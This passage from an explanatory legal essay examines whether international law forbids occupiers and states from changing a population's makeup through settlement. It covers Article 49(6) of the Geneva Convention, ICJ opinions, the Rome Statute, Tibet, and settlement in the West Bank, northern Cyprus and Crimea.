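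She may well be right about the evidence, but it matters only if the rule requires force. A ban on forced settlement alone would protect the occupier's citizens from their own government and leave the local inhabitants, whom Cohn had meant the paragraph to protect, exposed to any number of volunteers. Meron also doubted that all the Germans who moved east during the war did so under compulsion, since the Nazi authorities offered them land and other benefits. If some of those Germans were willing colonists, a rule limited to compulsion would miss part of the very practice that led to it. (A separate argument for the narrow reading comes from the law professor Eugene Kontorovich, who surveyed how states have treated settlement in other occupations.)

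Another objection is that Jordan was never the legitimate sovereign of the West Bank. Jordan held the territory from 1948 and annexed it in 1950, but only Britain and Pakistan recognised the annexation. Israeli lawyers, notably Yehuda Blum and Meir Shamgar, argued after 1967 that territory is occupied only if the army has ousted a legitimate sovereign. They relied on Article 2 of the convention, whose second paragraph refers to the occupation of "the territory of a High Contracting Party". Israel has accordingly denied that the convention legally applies to the West Bank, but has undertaken to follow its humanitarian provisions.

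Meron replied that the first paragraph of Article 2 applies the convention to every armed conflict between states that are parties to it. Israel and Jordan were parties, and they fought a war. The second paragraph "also" covers occupations that meet no armed resistance, such as that of Denmark in 1940, so it adds to the cases in the first paragraph rather than limiting them. He also argued that if a disputed title were enough to make the convention inapplicable, every conqueror would dispute the title of the state it had defeated. In any case, the disputed-title argument could not have justified settlement in the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria and which had never been part of the British Mandate for Palestine.

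The ICJ rejected the argument in 2004, and many defenders of Israel's position no longer rely on it. In *Understanding the Settlements Debate*, a reply to Meron, the Israeli national security law specialist Sharvit Baruch (2017) sees much merit in his view that occupied territory need not belong to another state. She argues instead that a sweeping ban on settlements ignores the claims Israel had to the land before the occupation. Occupation gives the occupier no new claim but does not cancel its earlier ones, and the 1949 armistice agreements expressly left such claims open. She argues that a ban also ignores the Oslo Accords, in which Israel and the Palestinians agreed to negotiate over both borders and settlements. Some settlements will probably end up on the Israeli side, since about 80 percent of the settlers live in blocks next to Israel's border.

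Her argument is stronger on what a peace agreement might look like than on whether Israel could move people in before there was one. A claim to land isn't a title to it, and if either claimant may settle the land while the claim is pending, settlement will change the territory under negotiation. In 2024, Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu made a related point, though they disagreed with the Court's finding that the occupation as a whole had become unlawful. They noted that the second Oslo agreement forbids both sides to change the status of the West Bank before the final talks, and concluded that any new settlement in Area C after 1995 also breaches that agreement. In a separate declaration, Tomka fully agreed that the settlements are illegal.

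Sebutinde took a more radical view of sovereignty. The League of Nations Mandate for Palestine had encouraged Jewish settlement, and under the doctrine of *uti possidetis juris* a new state inherits the boundaries of the administration it replaces. She argued that Israel has therefore had a claim to all of the Mandate's territory since 1948, so Article 49(6) is "wholly inapplicable". That conclusion would follow if the claim were valid, but the International Court of Justice held that Israel is not entitled to sovereignty over any part of the occupied Palestinian territory.

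The last objection is that settlers who buy houses and live in them peacefully seem to have done nothing wrong. Sebutinde added that some residents may hold title deeds from before 1967. Most of this is compatible with the rule, because the duty belongs to the state. A ministry can breach it by paying for a move even if the settler is entirely innocent, and a valid deed establishes who owns a plot but does not permit the occupying power to populate it. The idea of "maintenance" makes it harder to separate the state's conduct from the settler's. Suppose a family moves in without any help, and the army later guards its street. The occupying power has a general duty to keep public order, so protecting the family cannot be unlawful in itself. At some point, however, guards, piped water and a school amount to maintaining a settlement, and the opinion gives little guidance on where that point is.

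### The war crime

A state is responsible for breaching Article 49(6), but it took further treaties to make its officials personally liable. Under Article 85(4)(a) of Additional Protocol I, settlement is a grave breach only if someone commits it wilfully and in violation of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. Article 8(2)(b)(viii) of the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) then listed an occupier's transfer of its own civilians as a war crime. The University of Nottingham's *Transferring own civilians into occupied territory* shows that the clause also covers the deportation of the local population. Some countries have copied the crime into their own law. Kyrgyzstan's criminal code, which is in the University of Nottingham database, punishes it with twelve to fifteen years in prison.

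The Rome Statute refers to a transfer that the occupier carries out "directly or indirectly", a phrase that appears in neither of the older treaties. Dinstein explains it as a reminder that inducing or facilitating a transfer counts as well as compelling one, and quotes the view that the reminder was intended "as a snub to Israel". Some lawyers think that "indirectly" also covers omissions, such as a government's failure to stop its citizens from moving to the occupied territory. That would greatly extend the crime, since an occupier would have to police its border to keep its citizens from crossing.

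Under the Elements of Crimes, which the ICC's member states adopted to guide its judges, prosecutors must also prove a direct or indirect transfer, a connection with an international armed conflict, and the perpetrator's knowledge of the facts that made it an armed conflict. A footnote adds that judges must interpret "transfer" in line with international humanitarian law, which in effect means Article 49 and the ICJ's reading of it. The wording fits individuals badly, because no individual has a "civilian population" to transfer. The obvious defendants are ministers and senior officials who design or fund a settlement policy. It is much less clear how far liability extends below them, for example to a planner or a bank manager.

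Israel and Russia are not members of the ICC, but the court can try their nationals for crimes on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, as Palestine and Ukraine have. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I either. It has ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention, so Article 49(6) binds it whether or not the ban is also customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed. The ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law includes the ban as Rule 130, but Sharvit Baruch calls its customary status questionable. That status matters in Israel's own courts, because the Supreme Court has treated Article 49(6) as treaty law that parliament never incorporated and has declined to enforce it, although it has ordered the removal of settlers from private Palestinian land.

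Sharvit Baruch's main doubt about the crime is that it seems not to require a victim. International criminal law generally deals with harm to people's lives, bodies, property or other fundamental rights, but neither the Rome Statute nor the Elements requires that a transfer make any local inhabitant worse off. During the drafting of the Elements, states disagreed about whether prosecutors should have to prove that the transfer damaged the local population's economic situation or endangered its separate identity, and they left the question to the judges. When she wrote in 2017, no court had tried anyone for this crime.

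She sets out two approaches. Judges could convict only where the transfer is closely linked to direct and tangible harm, as when an occupier drives people out to make room for settlers. Or they could treat the crime as protecting the territory's demographic composition and, with it, its future status. She thinks the second approach makes the harm too remote and asks criminal courts to decide a question that states should negotiate. The ICJ's view that a breach does not require displacement counts against the first approach, especially as the footnote on "transfer" requires judges to follow humanitarian law. But the Court was deciding what a state may do, and a criminal court might reasonably require more to convict an individual.

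## Does the law protect a population's makeup or only its members?

Sharvit Baruch's doubt about the war crime depends on what Article 49(6) is for. A settlement that harms no individual inhabitant should hardly be a crime if the ban exists to protect individuals from harm. The lack of an individual victim matters much less if the ban exists to protect the inhabitants as a people, or to keep the territory's future open until a peace agreement. Article 49(6) gives no reason for the ban, and the sources that do give reasons disagree.

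### What the ban on settlement is for

The simplest answer is that the ban protects each inhabitant's land, livelihood and safety. This reading has some support in the ICRC's 1958 commentary, which says that wartime transfers into occupied territory "worsened the economic situation of the native population". Settlement can still harm inhabitants in this way. In its 2024 opinion, the International Court of Justice cited an Israeli official's statement that the authorities reject more than 90 percent of Palestinian applications for building permits, and UN data showing that Israel had demolished almost 11,000 Palestinian structures since 2009. Al-Khasawneh's final report lists rights that the arrival of settlers can violate, and many of them, such as the rights to property and housing, belong to individuals.

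The 1958 commentary also says that the transfers endangered the native population's "separate existence as a race". This is harder to describe as harm to individuals, because a group could lose its separate existence without any of its members losing anything. For example, every family in a town might keep its house and income while the newcomers' language replaced theirs in the schools, courts and shops, until after two or three generations the original group had merged into the new one.

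On a second view, based on self-determination, settlement is wrong because it weakens a people's power to decide its own political status. The main support is paragraph 239 of the 2024 opinion, where the International Court of Justice held that self-determination protects a people against acts "aimed at dispersing the population and undermining its integrity as a people". Read alone, that passage could give a people the right to remain the majority in its own territory, but the Court's examples all concern Palestinians who left or could not move freely. The Court recalled its 2004 finding that the wall had contributed to departures from some areas, which risked altering the territory's makeup. It then found that Israel's settlement policy, annexation and discriminatory laws had contributed to departures from Area C and East Jerusalem, and that restrictions on movement had divided the Palestinians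 of Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from one another.

East Jerusalem's residence permits, which the Court discussed earlier in the opinion, show how a government can cause people to leave without using soldiers. To keep their permits, Palestinians there have had to prove since 1995 that the city has been their "centre of life" for the past seven years. Israeli citizens face no such condition. By 2018 Israel had revoked the permits of more than 14,500 Palestinians.

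The Court described the rule as prohibiting acts "aimed at" dispersal. In the same paragraph, it found that Israel's policies undermined the integrity of the Palestinian people because they contributed to departures, without asking whether Israel had adopted each policy for that purpose.

Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court found that settlements and their roads had encircled Palestinian communities, leaving them in enclaves. It held that this undermined the unity of the territory, which it treats as part of self-determination. When it later considered whether the occupation itself was lawful, it listed the transfer of a growing number of Israelis among the policies that had changed the territory's makeup, and took these changes as evidence that Israel intended to stay permanently. But it never held that a fall in the Palestinians' share of the population was a wrong in itself.

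A court has good reason to be careful here, because the right of self-determination belongs to the Palestinian people, and the settlers are not part of that people. In principle, even a million settlers would not dilute the Palestinian vote on independence. But the settlers reduce the land available for a Palestinian state and make it much harder for an Israeli government to leave.

Under the status reading, the ban keeps the territory's future open until the war is formally over. A 1994 progress report in the study that Al-Khasawneh and Hatano began reproduces a clear statement of this view by Herbert Hansell, the legal adviser to the US State Department. In April 1978, Hansell wrote to two committee chairmen in Congress that one aim of the law of occupation is to reserve questions of territorial change and sovereignty until after the war. He concluded that Israel's settlements, of which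 there were then about 75, went beyond an occupier's powers because they seemed neither temporary nor necessary for orderly government or military needs.

The Security Council took a similar view. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 446* (1979), twelve members called on Israel to desist from any action that would change the legal status or geographical nature of the occupied territories or "materially" affect their "demographic composition", and in particular not to transfer its own civilians there. Norway, Britain and the United States abstained. A year later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 465* (1980), which states that all measures to change the territories' "physical character, demographic composition, institutional structure or status" have no legal validity. (Two days later President Carter disowned the American vote, blaming a failure of communication over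 the text's references to Jerusalem.)

Unlike Article 49(6), these resolutions expressly mention a population's makeup. But they list it with the territory's physical character and legal status as one of several things an occupier must not change. Both also describe settlement as a serious obstruction to peace. In 2015 the General Assembly was more explicit, objecting that Israel's attempts to alter the makeup of the territory were aimed at "prejudging the final outcome of peace negotiations".

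The International Court of Justice drew on these texts when it held that UN members must not recognise changes in the territory's makeup "except as agreed by the parties through negotiations". That exception fits the status reading best. If the territory's makeup were part of each inhabitant's protection under the Geneva Convention, the two governments could not give it up by agreement, because under Article 47 agreements between the occupier and the local authorities cannot deprive protected persons of the convention's benefits.

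The texts are less consistent about whether a measure's purpose or its effect counts. Resolution 446 covers any action that "would result in" the changes it lists, whereas Resolution 465 refers to measures that Israel took "to change" the territories. The Court told Israel to repeal measures "aimed at" modifying the makeup of any part of the territory. The difference matters little for settlement, which Article 49(6) forbids whatever its aim, but it would matter for a measure such as a planning rule that unintentionally drove people away.

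### When settlement displaces nobody

Suppose an occupier reclaims land from the sea off an occupied coast and builds a town there for 20,000 of its own civilians. Under the Court's interpretation of Article 49(6), the transfer is unlawful even though nobody loses a field or a house and the town has its own water and power.

The harm reading can explain this only if the ban is a precaution. A speed limit applies even on an empty road because a fixed rule works better than asking each driver to judge the danger. Settlement might be similar, since a harmless town may later need a security zone, a road inland and more land. This is a reasonable defence of a strict rule, but Hansell did not present the ban as a precaution. He wrote that it appears to apply "whether or not harm is done by a particular transfer", because settlement lies outside the powers of a temporary administrator. He also rejected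 the view, which he attributed to the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, that the ban covers only settlement that displaces local people. The convention forbids displacement separately, so on that view the sixth paragraph would add nothing.

The self-determination reading is stronger, but whether it covers the new town depends on the facts. The town may block a future state's only good harbour, or its residents may demand a vote. If neither happens, it is hard to say how the town stops the local people from choosing their future. The Golan Heights are also a problem for this reading, because the Security Council's resolutions apply to settlement there even though the territory's status is a matter between Israel and Syria, with no separate Golan people to decide it.

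The status reading gives the most direct answer. When peace talks begin, the town will be there, with 20,000 people who don't want to leave, and the occupier will have a new reason to keep the coast. This is true whether or not anybody lived on the site before or the settlers came willingly. The status reading also explains why the ban does not cover soldiers, who normally go home when an occupation ends.

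The Geneva Convention is a humanitarian treaty, and the 1958 commentary says that Article 47 aims to safeguard human beings, not the political institutions of the state. Cohn also spoke of protecting the inhabitants when he proposed the ban. But inhabitants have an interest in who will govern them after the war, even if settlement does them no harm today, so protecting claims to territory can also serve a humanitarian purpose. Most plausibly, the status reading explains how far the ban reaches, while the other two readings explain why it belongs in a treaty about civilians.

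The law of occupation does not guarantee a group a particular share of the population on any of these readings. If a group's share fell from 70 to 50 percent because its young people had fewer children or found work abroad, the occupier would have broken no rule unless its own policies had driven them out. The law protects a population's makeup as a means to other ends, and whether makeup deserves protection for its own sake is a question for moral philosophy.

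### The draft declaration of 1997

The status reading also has no obvious use in peacetime. When a government moves people within its own recognised territory, there is no pending peace conference to decide that territory's status, so any limit has to come from the rights of the people who live there.

The most ambitious attempt to write such a limit is the draft declaration on population transfer and the implantation of settlers, which experts prepared at a UN seminar in Geneva in February 1997. Al-Khasawneh attached it to his final report. Under Article 1, the declaration applies in all situations, including peacetime.

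Article 3 defines unlawful population transfer as a practice or policy with the "purpose or effect" of moving people into or out of an area without the free and informed consent of the people moved "and any receiving population". This goes well beyond the Geneva Convention, because a government could break the rule without meaning to and would need consent from people it did not plan to move.

The seminar did not explain how a receiving population would give its consent, although for development projects it recommended that governments negotiate with the elected representatives of the people they want to move, and offer those people equivalent land, housing and work. If every resident of the destination has to agree, one person can block a new town. If a majority is enough, the result may depend on where officials draw the boundary, because most residents of a valley might refuse newcomers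 whom most residents of the wider province would accept. A local veto could also protect segregation, since residents of a white American suburb in the 1970s could have cited a rule like this against public housing for Black families.

Article 5 repeats the ban on settlement by an occupying power and adds "inducement", which would have ended the argument over whether the ban covers settlers who move voluntarily. It also covers a power with "de facto control over a disputed territory", so a government could not avoid the ban by arguing that the territory had no legitimate sovereign before the government took control.

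Article 6 protects a population's makeup most directly. It prohibits policies whose purpose or effect is "changing the demographic composition" of a region where a minority or an indigenous population lives, whether by removing people, bringing in settlers or both. It does not require force or harm, and it does not mention consent. The ore mine from the discussion of definitions would probably violate it if enough workers came. However, even Article 6 does not cover births.

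Article 6 also has no exception for returns such as those to Kirkuk, so it is hard to reconcile with Article 8, which gives everyone the right to return to their place of origin. Under Article 13, the standard that most protects the victims of population transfer prevails, but this does little to resolve the conflict when both groups can claim to be victims.

Under Article 7, states cannot make a population transfer or exchange lawful by agreement if it violates fundamental human rights. This rule would have prohibited the compulsory exchange agreed at Lausanne and most of the transfers the Allies agreed to at Potsdam.

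Article 10 requires other states not to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it and, while it continues, to ensure that the transfer stops and its harmful consequences are reversed. These duties make sense for a deliberate policy of colonisation. Under an effect test, however, they would oblige foreign governments to treat the population of a mining region as an unlawful situation even if nobody had meant to change it. Article 9 adds criminal liability for individuals. Pelliconi also argues that states should not recognise the results of demographic engineering, but her definition includes only intentional changes, which makes her proposal much easier to defend.

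The declaration never became binding. In August 1997 the UN Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities welcomed it "as a first step" in *Freedom of movement and population transfer* (1997) and asked for Al-Khasawneh's report to be published. The Sub-Commission consisted of independent experts, so its approval did not commit governments. Its resolution affirmed people's right to remain in their homes and to return to them, but not any right of a receiving population to refuse settlers.

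Vareikis (2012), in *Enforced population transfer as a human rights violation*, writes that the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the draft declaration in 1998. This is doubtful, since the Sub-Commission had only proposed that the Council have the report published. He calls the declaration non-binding and urges European states to work for a treaty outlawing enforced transfers. He borrows the definition in Article 3 but confines his own report to compulsory transfers, which leaves out most of what is new in the draft.

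### Minorities and indigenous peoples

European governments accepted a binding rule, but a much narrower one. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities* (1995) prohibits measures that "alter the proportions of the population" in areas where minorities live, but only if the measures are also aimed at restricting the rights that flow from the convention's principles.

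The convention's official explanatory report shows that its drafters considered and rejected an effect test. They thought that measures with restrictive effects could be entirely legitimate, and gave the example of moving a village to build a dam. Their examples of forbidden measures included evictions, expulsions and the redrawing of administrative borders to restrict a minority's rights.

This purpose test is stricter than it first appears. It isn't enough that a government wanted to change the proportions. Even Messmer's 1972 letter about New Caledonia might not be enough. He wanted to prevent independence, which is not among the rights in the minorities convention. Those rights concern matters like language, education and participation in public life. A lawyer would have to argue that France meant to reduce the Kanak people's participation in public affairs, and the French government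 could reply that every Kanak would still have a vote. (The question is hypothetical, as France has not joined the convention.)

Article 8 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, calls on states to prevent, and provide redress for, any "forced population transfer" with the aim or effect of undermining indigenous peoples' rights. A transfer can qualify by its effect alone, but it must be forced. The 1994 draft covered any population transfer with such an aim or effect. The added word "forced" makes the clause hard to apply to settlers who come willingly.

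Another clause of Article 8 covers any action with the aim or effect of depriving indigenous peoples of their "integrity as distinct peoples", which is very close to the ICJ's later phrase about integrity as a people. It could perhaps apply to a large enough influx of voluntary migrants. But the clause protects a people's distinctness, not its share of the population, so a people that fell from 60 to 30 percent of a region's population while keeping its language, institutions and land would have difficulty relying on it. The declaration is also not binding as a treaty.

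International law lets a state protect a population's makeup by keeping newcomers out of a minority's region in some circumstances, but no widely binding rule clearly requires it to do so. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets everyone lawfully in a country choose where to live there, but permits restrictions necessary to protect the rights of others, among other grounds. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, cited limits on settling in the areas of indigenous or minority communities as an example of an acceptable restriction. Finland's Swedish-speaking Åland Islands have long limited outsiders' right to own land.

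### Genocide and births

Births can change a population's makeup without anybody moving. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide", included them in his original account. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), he described genocide as having two phases. The oppressor destroys the oppressed group's "national pattern", roughly its way of life, and then imposes its own. It can impose its pattern on the group if the group is allowed to remain, or on the land alone, by removing the group and settling its own nationals there. Lemkin's examples of German policy included restricting marriage between Poles and encouraging births among Germans in the occupied countries.

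The Genocide Convention of 1948 is much narrower. It lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A UN committee voted 25 to 16 that year to leave out cultural genocide, which excluded most of what Lemkin had meant by the imposition of a new way of life.

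The rule about children preserves a little of his idea, because the children survive but grow up as members of another group, and their own group loses its next generation. The law treats moving adults differently. In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the ICJ held that neither a policy of making an area ethnically homogeneous nor the operations to carry it out are genocide as such. Deporting a group's members, even by force, does not necessarily destroy the group. The Court noted that in 1948 states had rejected a Syrian proposal to add forcing people to abandon their homes to the definition of genocide. It added that expulsion can be evidence of an intent to destroy a group, and can itself be genocide if the perpetrator has that intent and the conditions are severe enough. On the evidence, it found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than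 7,000 men and boys in July 1995.

This distinction leaves a good deal of demographic engineering outside the convention. A government that wants a minority to be 10 percent of a region instead of 40 may not want to destroy it. Birth control raises the same difficulty. In 2021 an unofficial tribunal in London, chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, concluded that China had committed genocide by preventing births among the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. The Chinese government denies this and says it applies the same family-planning rules to every ethnic group. A court that found officials had targeted Uyghur births would still have to decide whether they meant to destroy a substantial part of the group or to slow its growth, and a fall in the birth rate is consistent with both.

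The law hardly restricts the opposite policy, in which a government encourages births in a favoured group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 births a year. If the government forces the first group down to 500, that group's share of all births falls from a half to a third. If it instead pays the second group to have 2,000, the first group's share also falls to a third. Forcing births down may be genocide, and will violate human rights even if it isn't. Paying for births may break only the ban on discrimination, and the government could comply with that ban by offering everyone the same payment, even if the second group was much more likely to take it up.

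There are good reasons to treat forced sterilisation and child benefits differently, since sterilisation injures a particular woman, while a child benefit injures nobody and helps the family that receives it. But if the law were meant to protect a population's makeup, the two policies would be equally objectionable. The difference in treatment suggests that the law here protects people's bodies and a group's existence, but not the group's relative size.

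### Tibet

Tibet shows how these rules apply to migration that a government regards as internal. Luo (2019), in *Creating "Strangers in Their Own Land"*, argues that China occupies Tibet and has given Han Chinese, the country's majority ethnic group, heavy incentives to move there. In her view, this settlement amounts to de facto annexation. She reports that the Chinese government considers Tibet part of China, and therefore holds that Han migration is domestic and the law on settlements does not apply.

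The government also disputes that newcomers are overwhelming the Tibetans. According to its own censuses, the Han share of the Tibet Autonomous Region rose from about 4 percent in 1990 to 6 percent in 2000, 8 percent in 2010 and 12 percent in 2020, when Tibetans still made up 86 percent. The number of Tibetans grew by about a million over those thirty years. Chinese officials present the migrants as workers, traders and specialists who help develop a poor region and often stay only a few years.

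Critics reply that the census leaves out soldiers stationed in the region and, because it is taken in November, misses many seasonal workers. The autonomous region also contains fewer than half of China's Tibetans. Many of the rest live in neighbouring provinces, where the Han share is often higher. Critics are also concerned about jobs in the towns, where Tibetans who speak little Chinese are at a disadvantage. The official figures don't support the claim that Tibetans have become a minority in the autonomous region, but they do show the number of Han residents rising from about 81,000 to 443,000, which accounts for a quarter of the region's population growth since 1990.

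Luo argues that settlement of this kind is unlawful even without proof of an occupation or armed conflict, because international law forbids acquiring territory by conquest. But a state cannot annex its own territory, so this argument still depends on the disputed claim that Tibet was not part of China when the Chinese army entered in 1950.

If one accepts China's premise, most of the peacetime rules are weak. Article 6 of the 1997 draft declaration would cover incentives for migration, and perhaps the railway to Lhasa that opened in 2006, if they caused the change in makeup. But the draft isn't binding. A purpose test like the one in the European minorities convention would require proof that China meant to restrict Tibetans' rights and not simply to develop the region. China voted for the UN declaration on indigenous peoples but says it has no indigenous peoples, and the migrants came voluntarily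 in any case. Migration alone is not one of the acts in the Genocide Convention. The ban on racial discrimination binds China and would cover unfair hiring, but a Han family's move to Lhasa does not violate it.

In 2008 the Dalai Lama's envoys asked the Chinese government to let Tibetan authorities regulate the settlement and employment of people from elsewhere in China. They said they did not want to expel long-term residents. The government refused, and Zhu Weiqun, one of the officials in charge of the talks, accused the Dalai Lama of planning ethnic cleansing. That accusation went far beyond the proposal, though a rule that excluded people for being Han would be discriminatory. A rule based on length of residence would be easier to defend, and China's law on ethnic autonomy already requires autonomous areas to adopt measures to control their transient population.

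International law would probably allow China to grant the envoys' request, but does not clearly require it to. The legal case against the incentives therefore depends mostly on whether Tibet was an independent state in 1950. If it was, and the occupation has never ended, Article 49(6) forbids the incentives outright. If Tibet was already part of China, no binding rule clearly forbids them as such, however much they change the population.

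## Has the prohibition been enforced?

Every state has accepted Article 49(6), the strictest rule against changing a population's makeup. Occupiers have still broken it repeatedly, and other governments have seldom made them stop.

### Kontorovich's survey

*Unsettled* (2017), a peer-reviewed article by Eugene Kontorovich, is the broadest study of this record. He looked for every occupation since 1949 in which civilians had moved into the occupied territory. Besides Israel's, he found eight: Indonesia's in East Timor, Morocco's in Western Sahara, Turkey's in Northern Cyprus, Syria's in Lebanon, Vietnam's in Cambodia, Armenia's in Azerbaijan, and Russia's in Crimea and in the Georgian region of Abkhazia. In *New research paper*, a post announcing the study on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he put the number of settlers in these cases at anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands. He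 wrote that perhaps every long occupation of habitable land next to the occupier's own has led to significant settlement.

This way of choosing cases suits the question of how governments react to settlement. It can't show how often the rule prevented settlement, because an occupation without settlers would not be in the sample. (The American and British occupation of Iraq in 2003 brought no settlers, though few people in Ohio or Kent would have wanted to move there.)

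Kontorovich found that international bodies did not invoke Article 49(6) against settlement outside Israel's case. The ICRC's study of customary law lists 107 instances in which states or UN bodies applied or interpreted the ban, and by his count all but two concern Israel. No occupier tried to discourage its citizens from moving into the territory it occupied or accepted that it had to. He compares Israel's case to India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961, arguing that a lawyer who studied only the reaction to Goa would conclude that states may annex territory by force. He concludes, in the abstract reproduced by Daily Alert's *Trending Topics*, that state practice gives no support to the idea that "mere facilitation or accommodation" of settlement breaks the rule.

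The argument is weakest where it infers agreement from silence. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice helps to interpret a treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on the meaning. But a government that ignores Moroccan settlers may simply want good relations with Morocco. Chigara (2021) observes in *Treaty-text Loyalists' Burden with Subsequent State Practice* that lawyers still argue about the role of later practice in treaty interpretation. The ICJ dealt with a similar problem in Nicaragua's case against the United States (1986), holding that conduct inconsistent with a customary rule should generally count as a breach of that rule, not as a sign that a new one has replaced it.

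Governments also objected more often than the count suggests. In 1975 the General Assembly urged all parties in Cyprus not to change the island's demographic structure. In 1984 the Security Council called it "inadmissible" to try to settle Varosha, an abandoned Greek Cypriot district of Famagusta, with anyone but its own inhabitants. Neither text cites Article 49(6), so a count of citations misses both, but they give little support to the view that settlement is lawful.

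The ICJ and the ICRC have since rejected the narrow reading, so Kontorovich's legal conclusion looks wrong, or at least has no support from the most authoritative court.

His evidence of selective enforcement is much harder to dismiss. Some of the imbalance has innocent explanations. Israel's occupation has lasted longer than most, its government denied that the convention applied, and the General Assembly adopts similar resolutions on it every year, which inflates the count. The Washington think tank FDD (2020) notes that other occupiers disguise their control by setting up proxy administrations. It's hard to believe that these reasons account for a ratio of 105 to 2. FDD found similar unevenness in trade. The United States and the European Union required special labels on goods from West Bank settlements, but let goods from Nagorno-Karabakh in as Armenian, although both recognised the region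 as part of Azerbaijan. (Azerbaijan retook it in 2023.)

*Settlers in Syria* describes a later case that attracted little legal attention. Turkey apparently steered Syrian refugees into formerly Kurdish districts it controlled in northern Syria, where many took over houses that Kurds had abandoned. Because the refugees were Syrian, the ban on moving an occupier's "own" population may not cover them, even though the Kurds lost their majority in some places, as they would have if the settlers had been Turkish.

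Selective enforcement doesn't make Israel's settlements lawful, but it does mean that most occupiers can expect no penalty for settling occupied territory.

### The West Bank and East Jerusalem

In 1978 Israel had about 75 settlements in the territories it had captured. By the summer of 2026 there were 192 settlements and 400 outposts in the West Bank alone, according to a Palestinian government commission quoted in Anadolu's *Illegal Israeli settlements, outposts in West Bank reach 592, says Palestinian body*. The number of settlers has grown as follows, mostly by official Israeli counts, which leave out unauthorised outposts:

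| Year | West Bank outside East Jerusalem | East Jerusalem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 79,000 | 135,000 | 214,000 |
| 2000 | 193,000 | 172,000 | 365,000 |
| 2010 | 314,000 | 199,000 | 513,000 |
| 2025 | 530,000 | 246,000 | 776,000 |

The ICJ's figures of just over 400,000 in 2004 and about 700,000 in 2024 fit this trend, though the later one seems to rest on slightly older data. The Palestinian commission counted 780,000 settlers at the end of July 2026. It counted 333,600 of them in Jerusalem, far more than the table shows, presumably because it includes settlements just outside the city limits. The totals are very close and come from opposite sides of the conflict, so the true figure is probably somewhat under 800,000. Births, rather than migration, account for much of the recent increase.

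Settlement expansion accelerated under the government that Benjamin Netanyahu formed at the end of 2022. Al-Manar's *Netanyahu's Government Led the Widest Wave of Settlement Expansion in the West Bank* (2026) summarises a report by Peace Now and Kerem Navot, two Israeli groups critical of the settlements. Between 2023 and 2025, they counted 185 new outposts and found that plans had advanced for 40,064 homes, 27,941 of them in 2025 alone, more than double the previous annual record. The government also approved 102 new settlements and outposts. It moved powers over planning, land registration and roads from the military administration to Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister, who also held a post in the defence ministry.

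About 130 of the new outposts were farms, mostly for grazing. A farm needs only a few people, but Peace Now and Kerem Navot estimate that such outposts now control more than 1,000 square kilometres, or roughly 18 percent of the West Bank. The number of settlers is therefore a poor guide to how much land Palestinians have lost. Human Rights Watch's *West Bank* (2026) reports that settler attacks are increasingly driving Palestinian communities from their homes, with dozens at risk of disappearing.

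Israeli settlement expansion did not slow in 2026. Zommer counted over 10,500 homes and 42 outposts in half a year (*A New Outpost Every Five Days*, 2026). In June, Smotrich said, "We are continuing to build the Land of Israel in practice" (The Irish Times, *Israel plans big settlement push across occupied West Bank*, 2026). Weill wrote that part of the government was officially considering annexing 82 percent of the West Bank (*Facing the threat of annexation in Palestine*, 2026). In mid-November, WAFA reported plans for another 895 homes (*Israeli authorities advance 11 settlement expansion plans in West Bank*, 2026).

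By early December 2026, the opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot had put together a coalition to replace Netanyahu's government, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, planned to vote on 10 December, according to The Levant Files' *Eisenkot Seals Coalition Deal With Ultra-Orthodox Party Ahead Of Thursday Vote* (2026). i24NEWS's *Eisenkot coalition deal pledges Oct. 7 state inquiry within two weeks* (2026) reports that the deal abolishes the additional minister's post in the defence ministry. That removes the office through which Smotrich ran settlement planning, but it does not by itself return those powers to the army or cancel any approved plan. A settlement freeze seems unlikely because the coalition includes both the left-wing Democrats and Yisrael Beiteinu, whose leader, Avigdor Lieberman, lives in a West Bank settlement.

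### Northern Cyprus and Crimea

The figures for other occupations are much less reliable. Turkey has controlled northern Cyprus since it invaded in 1974. A 2003 report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly estimated that 115,000 Turkish settlers lived there. The Turkish Cypriot administration's 2006 census counted about 178,000 citizens, roughly 45,000 of whom had parents from outside Cyprus, and another 78,000 residents who were not citizens. Much of the disagreement is about whom to count, because students and seasonal workers may go home, but farmers who came from Anatolia in 1976 and their grandchildren probably will not. Both sources are also about twenty years old, so one can say with confidence only that there are at least tens of thousands of settlers and may well be more than 100,000.

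Estimates for Crimea differ even more. Russian statistics suggest that a little over 200,000 people moved there from Russia in the years after the 2014 annexation. Ukrainian officials have given figures of 500,000 to 800,000, for a region that had about 2.3 million people beforehand. The Russian data miss people who never registered and do not show how many arrivals later left. Ukrainian officials cannot count people in Crimea, so they have to estimate. Even the lower figure would make this one of the larger movements of settlers since 1949.

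### What other states have done

The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but it has never done so over settlement. In Resolution 465 (1980), it asked states not to give Israel any help specifically for use in the settlements. In Resolution 2334, adopted in December 2016 with the United States abstaining, it called the settlements a "flagrant violation" of international law and asked states to distinguish in their dealings between Israel and the territories it occupied in 1967. Neither request carried a penalty. The United States vetoed a milder text in 2011, and Russia can veto any resolution on Crimea.

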